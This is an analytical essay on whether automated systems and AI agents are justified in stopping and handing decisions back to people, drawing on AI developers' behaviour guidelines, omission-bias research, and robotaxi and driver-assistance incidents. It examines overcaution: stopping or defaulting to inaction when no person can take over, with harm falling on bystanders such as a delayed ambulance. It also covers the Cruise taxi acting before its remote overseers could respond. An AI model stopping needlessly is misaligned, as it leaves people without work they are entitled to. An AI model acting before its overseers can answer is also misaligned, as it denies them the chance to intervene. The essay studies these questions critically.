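# Handing control back to humans as a reason for AI systems to stop

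## The argument that stopping returns a decision to people

Many automated systems stop when they meet a situation they cannot handle, and pass the next decision to a person. An airliner's autopilot disconnects and leaves the pilots to fly. A car with driver assistance sounds a chime and stops steering. A software agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, stops and asks its user a question. Designers often defend these stops by saying that they return the decision to people who can be held responsible for it. This defence depends on several claims about the person who takes over. Long experience with aircraft, and more recent experience with cars, provides evidence about whether those claims hold.

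The Model Spec is the public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the edition of 29 October 2026 includes an illustration in which a user has authorised ChatGPT to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if a question comes up about the bank details. Suppose the March invoice carries a new account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have broken into its email and sent an invoice with a different account number, and the model cannot tell which. It holds the payment, writes to the company's treasurer, who gave it the authority to pay, and waits for a reply.

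That stop is a *handback*, in which an automated system gives up control, or declines to go on, and leaves the next decision to a person. The *recipient* is the person or team the system addresses the handback to, in this case the treasurer. A *takeover* happens only when the recipient assumes control, here by reading the message and deciding whether to pay. A handback can occur without a takeover, for example if the treasurer never opens the message.

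Written out as premises, the argument for stopping runs like this:

1. The stop leaves the decision open. Whatever the system might have done, a person can still do, or refuse to do, afterwards.
2. A recipient exists, and the handback reaches them.
3. The recipient has time to understand the situation and act before events settle the outcome.
4. The recipient is competent to make the decision and to carry it out.
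5. The recipient is rightly accountable for the decision, meaning that they are the one who ought to explain it and bear its consequences.

So the stop puts the decision in accountable hands.

All five premises plausibly hold in the invoice example. The money is still in the account, the treasurer reads her mail, the supplier allows thirty days, a phone call to the supplier will clear the matter up, and the budget is hers. But small changes to the example can each make a premise false. If the payment keeps an insurance policy in force and is due at midnight, an unanswered stop lets the policy lapse, so stopping doesn't keep the decision open. If the treasurer left the company last month, the message goes to a mailbox nobody reads. If her replacement has only ever watched the software pay invoices, he may not know how to check one. Even if each premise held nine times in ten, independently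 of the others, all five would hold only about six times in ten.

### Better decisions, or the right to decide

People can mean two different things by this argument. In the outcome version, stopping is good because people will decide better than the uncertain system would. In the legitimacy version, stopping is good because people have the right to make the decision, even if they decide worse than the system would.

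The outcome version is a bet, and it is possible to write down what has to be true for the bet to pay. Let *A* stand for how well things go if the system acts on its own judgement, *H* for how well they go if a person takes over, *N* for how well they go if the system stops and nobody takes over, and *p* for the chance of a takeover. Stopping is the better policy when

*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *N* > *A*.

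In an invented example, the system acting alone gets things right 90 times in 100, a person who takes over gets them right 98 times in 100, and a stop that nobody answers ends well half the time. Stopping then gives better results on average only if *p* is above five in six. Although the person makes a fifth as many errors as the system, handing back control still gives worse results if one message in four goes unanswered. *H* also has to measure how well the person decides after the handback, with whatever time, information and practice they then have, rather than how well they would decide in calmer conditions.

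The outcome version of the argument depends on the decision still being open, someone being available to take it over, and that person having enough time to make it. The person must also decide better than the system would have, by enough to outweigh whatever is lost by stopping. Accountability matters here only as an incentive, because people who expect to answer for a decision may take more care over it.

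The legitimacy version depends most on accountability. The recipient must be the person whose decision it is, not just someone nearby. The decision must still be open, and the recipient must know about it, or they can't exercise their right to decide. This version requires less competence. A patient may refuse an operation against good medical advice, and the doctors need only establish that she understands what she is refusing. Similarly, the recipient needs enough time to make a real choice, though perhaps not enough to make the best one.

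Supporters of the legitimacy version sometimes miss that it does not always favour stopping. A person can exercise the right to decide in advance, as the treasurer did when she told the model to pay the recurring invoices without asking. A model that stopped at each one would override her decision. The changed bank details matter because they raise doubt about whether her permission covers this payment.

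### What the developers have written

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues mostly make the outcome version of the argument in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper written when GPT-4 was the current model. They write that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. Requiring the user to authorise such an action first is a standard way to limit the worst failures. They also suggest that agents "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them, and that developers train agents to notice when they are unsure what the user wants and to ask. They raise the legitimacy version only in a footnote, where they observe that a human in the loop may serve purposes other than reliability, such as assigning liability or preserving human dignity.

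They value even accountability for its effect on outcomes. They want at least one "human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that somebody has an incentive to prevent it. The entity may be a corporation, which can be liable for a payment that its treasurer never saw. This requirement is therefore looser than premise 5, which concerns the particular person who receives the decision.

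Shavit and colleagues also identify weaknesses in the argument. A user who must approve many actions will approve each one quickly, and approval can become a "rubber stamp". In their hypothetical case, a lender's chatbots fail on 1 per cent of loan applications and a few staff handle those, so if all the chatbots fail at once, the whole operation halts. They add that people may lose their expertise where agents do all the work. Shutting a system down may also do more harm than good if it is helping, however badly, in a life-threatening emergency.

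The current Model Spec puts much more weight on legitimacy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the central passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI worries there about a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants and so "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, or suggest a second look at an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". This reasoning applies even if the user chooses badly. In a more explicit example that Clubic reports, the model agrees a $4,000 budget and a twenty-four-hour deadline with the user before booking a business trip to London, and must then keep within those limits even where going outside them would serve the user's interests.

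In another of OpenAI's examples, a model stops just before acting. A user asks for chicken pad thai from anywhere nearby for under $20 and tells the model to place the order. The model has access to an old confirmation email that mentions a severe peanut allergy. In the response that OpenAI marks as good, the model finds a restaurant, mentions the allergy before ordering, and asks whether to add a note. OpenAI marks two other responses as bad. One places the order and ignores the allergy. The other places the order with an allergy note, without asking the user first. This looks reasonable on health grounds alone, but OpenAI objects that the model took something the user had told one restaurant and passed it to another without permission.

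thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about hard cases, and finds this one odd, since pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts. For the handback argument the example is easy in a further way. The user typed the request a moment ago, is presumably still there, knows more about the allergy than anyone, and loses nothing by a short delay. OpenAI has built the premises about reach, time and competence into the scene.

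OpenAI does not want its models to stop at every doubt, either. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The principles for agents that it added in September 2025, as summarised in its *Model Release Notes*, compare the model to a consultant who works within an agreed scope, prefers reversible steps and discloses irreversible ones. The October 2026 edition makes the control of side effects a user-level principle, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, so a user can explicitly override it. The edition also adds guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. All of this describes an aim, and OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully live up to the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent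 at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains both the outcome version and the legitimacy version of the argument, and is more explicit than OpenAI about the drawbacks of stopping. Anthropic notes that waiting for a person on long autonomous tasks can waste a lot of time, and it wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that people can see and undo. Its strongest advice to pause applies just before a destructive action, when a human check is most likely to be worth the delay. This reasoning is about outcomes, as is Anthropic's main argument for human oversight in general, which is that nobody can yet verify an AI system's values and reasoning well enough to do without a check on them. But Anthropic relies almost entirely on legitimacy when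 it explains why its own official processes should have the last word on safety. It disclaims any special wisdom and points to the laws and norms that currently make it responsible for Claude.

### The pull of doing nothing

The handback argument also deserves scrutiny because people tend to prefer inaction even without it. They tend to judge harm from inaction more leniently than equal harm from action, which psychologists call omission bias.

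Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, measured this reluctance with a hypothetical choice. A flu epidemic will kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the flu completely but sometimes kills through side effects. They asked people for the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child. Somebody who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people gave a figure well below 9. Among those who showed the reluctance, the average was about 5, so on average they would turn down a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, even though it would cut the risk of death by 40 per cent. Answers were much the same when people chose as policymakers for large numbers of children. Some explained that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but less responsible, or not at all, for a death from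 the flu.

A variation in the same experiments is closer to the situation of an uncertain AI system. Ritov and Baron told some people that the vaccine's deaths would all fall within a particular risk group, and that no test could show whether a given child belonged to it. People became more reluctant to vaccinate, although the overall chance of death stayed the same. Knowing that a relevant fact existed made acting seem worse, even though waiting could not reveal it.

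These choices were hypothetical, and researchers have since disagreed about how general the effect is. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) worded vaccination questions differently and did not find a general bias towards omission. Baron and Ritov replied that many individuals show the bias even when the average hides it. Even if only some people have the bias, it matters here because a stop looks like an omission. At least some of the people who design, test and review automated systems will probably forgive harm that follows a stop more readily than harm that follows an action, and they may not notice that they are doing it.

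Not everyone regards the asymmetry as a mistake, and philosophers have long defended a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. In Philippa Foot's example, a driver is hurrying to save five people from a rising tide. He may drive past one other person who also needs rescue, and so let that person die, but he may not drive over someone trapped on the road to reach the five in time, even though one person dies in either case. Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that a person's body and belongings are truly their own only if morality protects them from both harmful intrusions by other people and unlimited demands to give them up for other people's benefit. Constraints on doing harm protect against the intrusions, and permissions to allow harm protect against the demands.

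It is hard to justify a machine's preference for stopping by the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Warren Quinn (1989) described a case in which you have just taken over a train that is running under automatic control to the rescue of five people. You see someone trapped on the track ahead, but you don't brake because you want the train to reach the five. Quinn counts this as harmful *positive* agency, roughly on a par with driving over the person yourself, because the train does the harm and you intend it to keep going. If he is right, an agent that does nothing may still be doing harm rather than merely allowing it. It is also unclear whether an AI system is the kind of agent to which this moral distinction applies.

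Much of the handback argument's appeal is that it avoids these disputes. On this argument, stopping is valuable because the decision then goes to a person who is entitled to make it or likely to make it well. Since inaction isn't treated as better in itself, someone who thinks that killing and letting die are morally equivalent can accept the argument. It therefore gives a principled reason to prefer stopping, rather than the mere inclination that omission bias provides, but that reason is only as strong as the argument's premises are in the case at hand.

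### A test for the real reason

Someone who simply feels safer when an AI system does nothing may sincerely believe that the point of stopping is to keep people in charge. One way to check is to imagine an otherwise identical situation in which nobody can take control. If handing back control is the real reason for stopping, that reason should weaken as a person becomes less likely to take over, and disappear when nobody can. If the preference for stopping stays just as strong, it rests on something else.

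In the formula above, this means letting *p* fall to zero, which leaves a comparison between an unattended stop (*N*) and the system's own best action (*A*). *N* may still be higher. Suppose the treasurer is unreachable for a month and the invoice falls due within the week. Holding the payment no longer gives anyone a decision to make before the deadline. It may still be right to hold it, because money sent to a fraudster is usually gone for good and a late fee is small. But that is a precautionary reason, and it needs separate evidence about how common the fraud is and the consequences of paying late. If the supplier were a hospital's only source of oxygen, that evidence might favour paying.

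By this test, returning the decision to a person cannot fully explain some of the developers' own rules. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-ranking principles conflict, and the rule does not require that a person be available to resolve the conflict. Anthropic similarly treats refusal as always compatible with its absolute prohibitions, whether or not anyone is available, though it warns that refusing can conflict with Claude's other priorities. Asking about the peanut allergy does pass the test, because the question would be pointless if the user could not be reached. The model would then have to weigh the order on other grounds.

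Under this test, a recipient who will be available tomorrow still counts if the decision will still be open then. A system will often be unsure whether anybody is there, and this reason to stop should then weaken in proportion to the doubt but need not vanish. A preference for stopping may still be right when it fails the test, but its defenders need a different argument, and they may have a good one. A developer might want a system to stop in the same way whether or not anyone is available, because a system that stops less readily when it concludes that nobody can answer has a reason to reach that conclusion, and an attacker has a reason to encourage it. This argument for predictable rules has to count the harm done when the system stops and nobody responds.

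## Whether a stop leaves the decision open

The first premise of the handback argument is that after the system stops, a person can still do, or refuse to do, whatever it might have done. This is easy to accept in the invoice example, because a treasurer who takes a day to answer still has the same two options. It is harder to accept for an airliner, because when the autopilot disconnects, the aircraft keeps moving at several hundred miles an hour and will eventually come down even if nobody chooses where.

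A stop leaves the decision open if the situation stays as it is when control ceases, as it does with an unsent payment or a parked car. The situation keeps changing with an aircraft in flight, a car in a lane that traffic is using, or a patient in mid-operation with an open artery, so stopping in these cases amounts to choosing whatever happens when the process is left alone.

In the formula for the outcome version of the argument, *H* stood for how well things go if a person takes over. If a process holds still, *H* is about the same whether the person arrives in a second or an hour. If it continues, *H* usually falls as the person takes longer, and may fall to zero. The *time budget* is the time between the handback and the last moment at which the recipient can prevent the harm. Most time budgets are limited. The payment has a due date, and a car parked on a beach is safe only until the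 tide comes in. But a well-trimmed airliner may fly steadily for a while with nobody touching the controls. So whether a process "holds still" depends partly on how quickly somebody can respond.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. When a fault occurs, a *fail-safe* system stops performing its function and enters a state where that does no harm. On many trains, air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so if the pipe breaks, the pressure drops and the train stops. This is usually safe because signals keep other trains away from a stationary train, but a motorway has no such signals to protect a stopped car.

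A *fail-operational* system keeps doing its job after a fault, generally because it has backup parts that can take over. Airliners with electronic flight controls carry several computers because the controls can't be safely switched off in the air. A *fail-degraded* system also keeps working, but at reduced performance. In practice, these terms are used more loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that publications on automated driving use such terms widely without defining them, and that most automotive safety standards don't define them either.

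Stopping and handing back control is a fail-safe, so it needs a safe state to stop in. Designers of automated vehicles call that state the *minimal risk condition*, a stable state, such as being parked off the carriageway, that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, defines it only as a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway might qualify. SAE J3016 also states that safety is outside its scope.

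A stop does not necessarily achieve minimal risk in the ordinary sense of the term. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), engineers do not usually consider a stop in a motorway traffic lane safe, and the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. If a vehicle does stop in a lane, a remote operator should check whether it can still reach the shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a manoeuvre that takes no account of the surroundings does not count as "minimal risk" even if it happens to end well. The wording of international rules may also be growing more modest. In May 2026, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, a drafting proposal would have replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". A United Nations forum approved the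 first global regulations for automated driving systems in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

Stopping in its lane can still be the best a damaged vehicle can do. An investigation report that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators reproduces the company's scale of "degraded states". With a minor fault, the car keeps working until the end of its shift. With a more serious one, it pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road. If it has partly lost its main driving system, it slows gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and if it has lost that system entirely, it brakes to a halt in its lane. The car has less choice about where to stop as it loses ability, which is a reason for a system to hand back control early, while it can still reach a place where waiting is safe.

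### Two Teslas on American freeways

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the danger of a car stopped in a live lane, but it is much less clear whether they involved a handback.

At about 9:25 pm on 6 October, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, where the limit is 65 mph. Two articulated trucks were approaching in the same lane, according to the police account in FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025). One driver tried to avoid the Tesla but clipped its rear, pushing it off the road and into the side of the other truck. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died at the scene. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that the Florida Highway Patrol could not explain why the car had stopped.

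The second crash happened just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. According to the public information summarised in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), another 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live lane when a Ford F-350 pickup hit it across its full rear, and the Tesla's driver died.

Early news reports did not mention driver assistance. Electrek linked the crashes to it by comparing the place, time, vehicle and outcome of each crash with Tesla's filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. Manufacturers must report crashes that caused injury, death or a tow if a driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. These systems steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise them throughout. In both filings, Tesla recorded the system as "verified engaged"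 and the car's speed as 0 mph.

Tesla blacked out the narrative in both filings as confidential business information, so the public does not know why either car stopped. It also withheld the software version, so it is unclear whether the drivers were using Autopilot or the more advanced system Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none. The records were still redacted in November 2026, when Hill and Parkinson (2026) covered further cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. No investigator appears to have published a cause for the two stops since.

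Electrek suggests two possible causes for the Florida stop. One is phantom braking, in which the system brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The other is a medical emergency in which the system held the car where it was. The driver could also have braked within the 30-second window, so the word "engaged" doesn't establish that the system stopped the car.

Phantom braking would be a malfunction, not an attempt to return a decision to anyone. A stop for an unresponsive driver would be a deliberate safety measure, and Teslas do make such stops. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026) describes how a heavily intoxicated woman fell asleep on her way home and the car stopped on the highway after the system detected that she was not responding. Stopping there was probably better than driving on unsupervised, but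 worse than stopping on the shoulder.

The two October 2025 crashes show that a car with driver assistance in recent use can end up stationary in fast traffic, and that its driver may then have little time to respond. They do not establish how often driver assistance leaves cars in live lanes, or that it did so in either case. It is also unclear how much time the drivers had, because the fields that Tesla left readable do not include how long each car had been stationary.

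### The robotaxi that should have stayed where it was

A car stopped in a lane should not always get out of it, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows. The figures below come from the engineering consultancy Exponent, whose partly redacted analysis is part of the report that Cruise filed.

A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with the woman underneath, then moved off again at 1.83 seconds to pull over. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped again, 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived with severe injuries.

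Two errors led to the second movement. The collision software had lost reliable track of the woman and wrongly classified a frontal impact as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the taxi to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after this kind of side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because its map mislabelled the lane edge, the software did not treat this position as acceptable. The taxi therefore moved off to look for a minimal risk condition, when staying still would have been safer. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

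The taxi requested help from Cruise's remote staff in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. The staff had a video and audio connection within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Formally, the taxi handed control back, but it gave the staff only a twentieth of a second before acting on its own. Koopman argues that a short wait for remote assistance after a collision is justified, whatever the public pressure to clear the road.

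Officials and residents had complained for months about Cruise taxis blocking streets. Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that these complaints may be why Cruise programmed the immediate pull-over, though the redacted report gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. The complaints had some basis, since stationary robotaxis do cause problems for other people. Waymo's did in December 2025, when they waited at dark junctions for remote staff during a power cut, according to the Cyprus Mail.

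Koopman also advises readers to assume that the report presents Cruise as favourably as possible. If so, the facts that matter here are easier to trust, because they count against the company.

### Ten seconds and two minutes

Suppose a car stops itself on a freeway at night. The driver is awake and the car still works. Traffic moves at 65 mph, with ten vehicles a minute in each lane. The table compares the driver's options on the hard shoulder with those in a live lane.

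| Time since the stop | On the hard shoulder | In a live lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Wait, call for help, leave by the side away from traffic, or rejoin the road when there is a gap | Drive on or steer for the shoulder if there is a gap; switch on the hazard lights; getting out means crossing traffic |
| 10 seconds | The same | The same if every approaching driver has braked or changed lane; otherwise the crash has happened |
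| 2 minutes | The same, and the driver may already be behind the barrier | Perhaps an easier escape, if traffic has queued behind the car; perhaps only rescue |

The live-lane column is based on stopping distances. At 65 mph a vehicle covers about 95 feet a second. Exponent's analysis for Cruise cites research that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to a readily identifiable hazard directly ahead. A stationary car at night may be harder to identify. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking on a dry road (0.7 *g*), an approaching driver needs roughly 345 feet to stop. At 25 mph, the limit on the street where the Cruise taxi stopped, the same driver needs about 85 feet, so stopping in lane is much less risky on a city street than on a highway.

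Driving away also takes time. If the stopped car accelerates steadily to 65 mph in eight seconds, it needs about 380 feet of clear road behind it, or the next driver will have to brake or swerve.

Now give each approaching driver an invented 1 in 100 chance of failing to avoid the stopped car. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one collision after *n* vehicles is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

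The chance of a collision is 2 per cent after ten seconds, when about two vehicles have arrived, and 18 per cent after two minutes, when twenty have. If the chance on the shoulder is 1 in 100,000 for each passing vehicle, it reaches about 1 in 5,000 over the same two minutes. Real risks would depend on the light and the traffic, and would drop once a queue had formed behind the car. Still, a driver can reasonably spend two minutes thinking on the shoulder but not in the live lane.

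### What the first premise requires

Premise 1 holds only if the system leaves things in a state that can last, without serious harm, for at least as long as the recipient is likely to need. The options the recipient would want must also still exist at the end of that time. People cannot reliably judge either condition by whether anything is moving.

This requirement leads to opposite actions on the freeway and in San Francisco. A working car on a freeway should normally reach the shoulder before it hands back control, because a person on the shoulder can still choose to drive on, while a person in the live lane may have no choices left within seconds. A robotaxi that has just hit somebody should normally stay put. Remote staff can still tell it to pull over a minute later, but if it moves and drags the person, they cannot undo that. In both cases the better action leaves more for a person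 to decide, and the system needs some knowledge of its surroundings to identify that action. The Cruise taxi had wrong information about both the woman and the lane. A system that has just had a collision should treat its own picture of the scene as unreliable, which is a reason to require a person's approval before it moves.

When a system has no safe state to wait in, as in flight, it has to keep control until a person is ready to take over. A self-driving car will sometimes be too badly damaged to do that or to reach the shoulder, and stopping in its lane may then be the least harmful option left. Its designers can defend that stop as a way to limit damage, but they can claim it returns the decision to a person only if that person has time to decide before the next vehicle arrives.

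## When nobody is there to take over

The second premise of the handback argument is that a recipient exists and that the handback reaches them. If the recipient is a treasurer who has left the company, the staff list shows that she has gone. Absence is harder to spot on the road, where the nominally available person may be at work but busy with other requests in one design, or in the driver's seat but thinking about something else in another.

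### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Many traffic lights went dark. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates Waymo's driverless taxis in the city, asked the company what the taxis had done. Waymo (2026) replied that 829 of its vehicles had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

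Waymo designs its cars to treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car can do this unaided, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The car hands back only this decision and still does the driving. Waymo says the answers usually come promptly.

Some signals had failed by noon, but Waymo reports no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to the depot.

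The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., nearly two for each car. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with people retrieving the car.

Waymo points out that not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Heavy traffic, other people's erratic driving or routine events such as a crowded merge may have caused some of them. Without an expert review of each stop, Waymo adds, nobody can be certain that the car needed the remote help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith quotes a company blog post according to which its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, there was fewer than one long stop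 for every four crossings.

The 96 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks because it doesn't account for how long the stops lasted. A two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one if the car drives away in the end. The commission had asked about duration, but Waymo did not provide it in its reply. According to SFCTA, company representatives at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

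The hearing did establish some of the costs. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, which fits the company's percentage, and emergency crews moved at least two of the cars themselves. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Between them they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters who were responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. (SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This is hard to square with a fleet of 829 and probably counts stops as cars.)

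City staff had trouble reaching Waymo too. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo also blamed the slow answers on the hotline on the surge in requests from its cars. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," its representative Sam Cooper told the hearing.

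Much of the harm from these unanswered stops (*N* in the earlier formula) fell on people unconnected with the cars, such as whoever was waiting for the ambulance. Emergency crews had to take over some of the work because they were nearby. City officials objected at the hearing that removing the cars was not their responsibility, and Waymo agreed that it had relied too much on first responders.

### Why the requests arrive together

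A robotaxi company can employ far fewer human assistants than it has cars, because on an ordinary day the cars need help at different times. In a power cut, hundreds of cars run into the same problem around the same time. A simple queueing model shows how quickly this can overwhelm the staff.

Suppose that *N* cars share *c* assistants (*N* here is a number of cars, not the value of an unanswered stop), and that each answer takes an assistant *S* minutes. After one answer, a car drives for *Z* minutes before it needs another. It then waits *R* minutes, counted from sending the request to receiving the answer. Each car therefore sends one request every *Z* + *R* minutes, and the whole fleet sends *N* / (*Z* + *R*) requests a minute. The assistants can give at most *c* / *S* answers a minute. When there are enough requests to keep every assistant busy, these two rates settle at the same value,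 and rearranging gives

*R* = *N* × *S* / *c* − *Z*.

If Waymo's 829 cars shared 70 assistants, each answer took half a minute, and each car drove for two minutes between requests, the average wait would be about 3.9 minutes. All of these inputs except the number of cars are invented. If each car needed help only once an hour, most of the assistants would be idle and the formula, which would give a wait of minus 54 minutes, would not apply. The real wait would be about half a minute, the time it takes to answer.

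The 70 assistants in this example can answer 140 requests a minute, so the queue builds up only when the fleet sends more than that.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Requests a minute if no car had to queue | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14 | About half a minute |
| 10 | 79 | About half a minute |
| 4 | 184 | 1.9 minutes |
| 2 | 332 | 3.9 minutes |

Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so the figure of 70 is only an illustration, and it may be too high. Koopman, whose work on the Cruise crash appeared above, estimated "a few dozen" in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). With 35 assistants, the wait in the worst row of the table would be nearly ten minutes.

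Hiring enough assistants for the worst evening would be expensive. The company in the example would need at least 166 if every car sent a request every two minutes, but could manage with seven if every car sent one an hour. A company that staffs for ordinary demand, even with a large margin, may therefore have nobody free in an emergency.

The invented numbers describe a worse evening than the real one. At 140 answers a minute, the assistants would have handled 7,700 requests in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended its service, with an average wait of nearly four minutes. Waymo logged only 1,593 long stops in eleven hours. But the model leaves out that waiting cars block other cars, which makes real queues worse. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from that Saturday. Clearing a car at the back doesn't help until somebody clears the car in front. He suggests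 that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays, beyond those caused by a shortage of staff.

Smith was speculating in the days after the blackout, and he considered two other explanations. The power cut might have disabled the wireless links, or the cars' software might have rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's later filing describes a surge in requests and slow responses, and mentions neither problem. That supports the backlog explanation, though the filing is the company's own account.

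### Asking people less often

As part of its remedy, Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. It also has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. Fewer requests should mean shorter waits, because under the formula every extra minute between requests takes a minute off the wait while the queue lasts. In the example, the queue disappears once cars can drive for about five and a half minutes without asking.

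This remedy is awkward for anyone who defends the stops as a way to keep people in charge, because it lets the cars make more of the decisions. It is probably still the right change. A car that can treat a junction as a four-way stop can reasonably proceed on its own, and a car whose request goes unanswered is stuck in the road. By the test proposed earlier, handing back control is a weaker reason to stop when an answer is less likely. However, the change removes human checks when the streets are most unusual. Waymo's filing does not give the number of mistakes those checks had caught, so it is hard to tell how much safety the cars lose by asking less.

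Smith thinks the stops also bear on how regulators should classify the cars. SAE J3016, which defines the minimal risk condition, also grades driving automation by level. A Level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, whereas a Level 3 system may depend on a person to take over. Smith says Level 3 is arguably the better label if a car waiting for remote help simply pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. A developer who accepted that label would be admitting that the design needs a person available to take over.

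### Two later stalls

Waymo's cars came to a standstill in San Francisco twice more in 2026, in July and November. The public evidence doesn't establish that a shortage of assistants caused either standstill.

On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in and around the Presidio, a large park, after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion. Many people nearby reported losing mobile phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Either problem could plausibly cause such a stall, but Waymo did not confirm either in its statement.

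SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) summarises a *San Francisco Chronicle* report of what may be a different problem. A line of Waymos sat behind a disabled one at a junction instead of driving around it. Human drivers further back slowly realised the line was not moving and overtook it. If the cars' software classified the line as ordinary traffic, the cars may never have requested help, and extra assistants would not have freed them.

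In heavy rain on November 18, one Waymo stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, and another idled in the road and told its rider to stay inside. Waymo paused its service in the city, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The article includes no explanation from Waymo and does not mention remote assistance. The company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, so it is at least partly desirable for its cars to avoid water. Even a remote assistant who answered at once might have told the car to stay out of the water.

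All three events affected many cars at once. This matters for any company that plans its human support assuming problems come one by one, though only the December stall clearly involved a queue for human answers.

### The driver who is there but not watching

There is no queue or phone line between a car and the driver behind the wheel, but the driver may still fail to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined two such cases in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es on different highways hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

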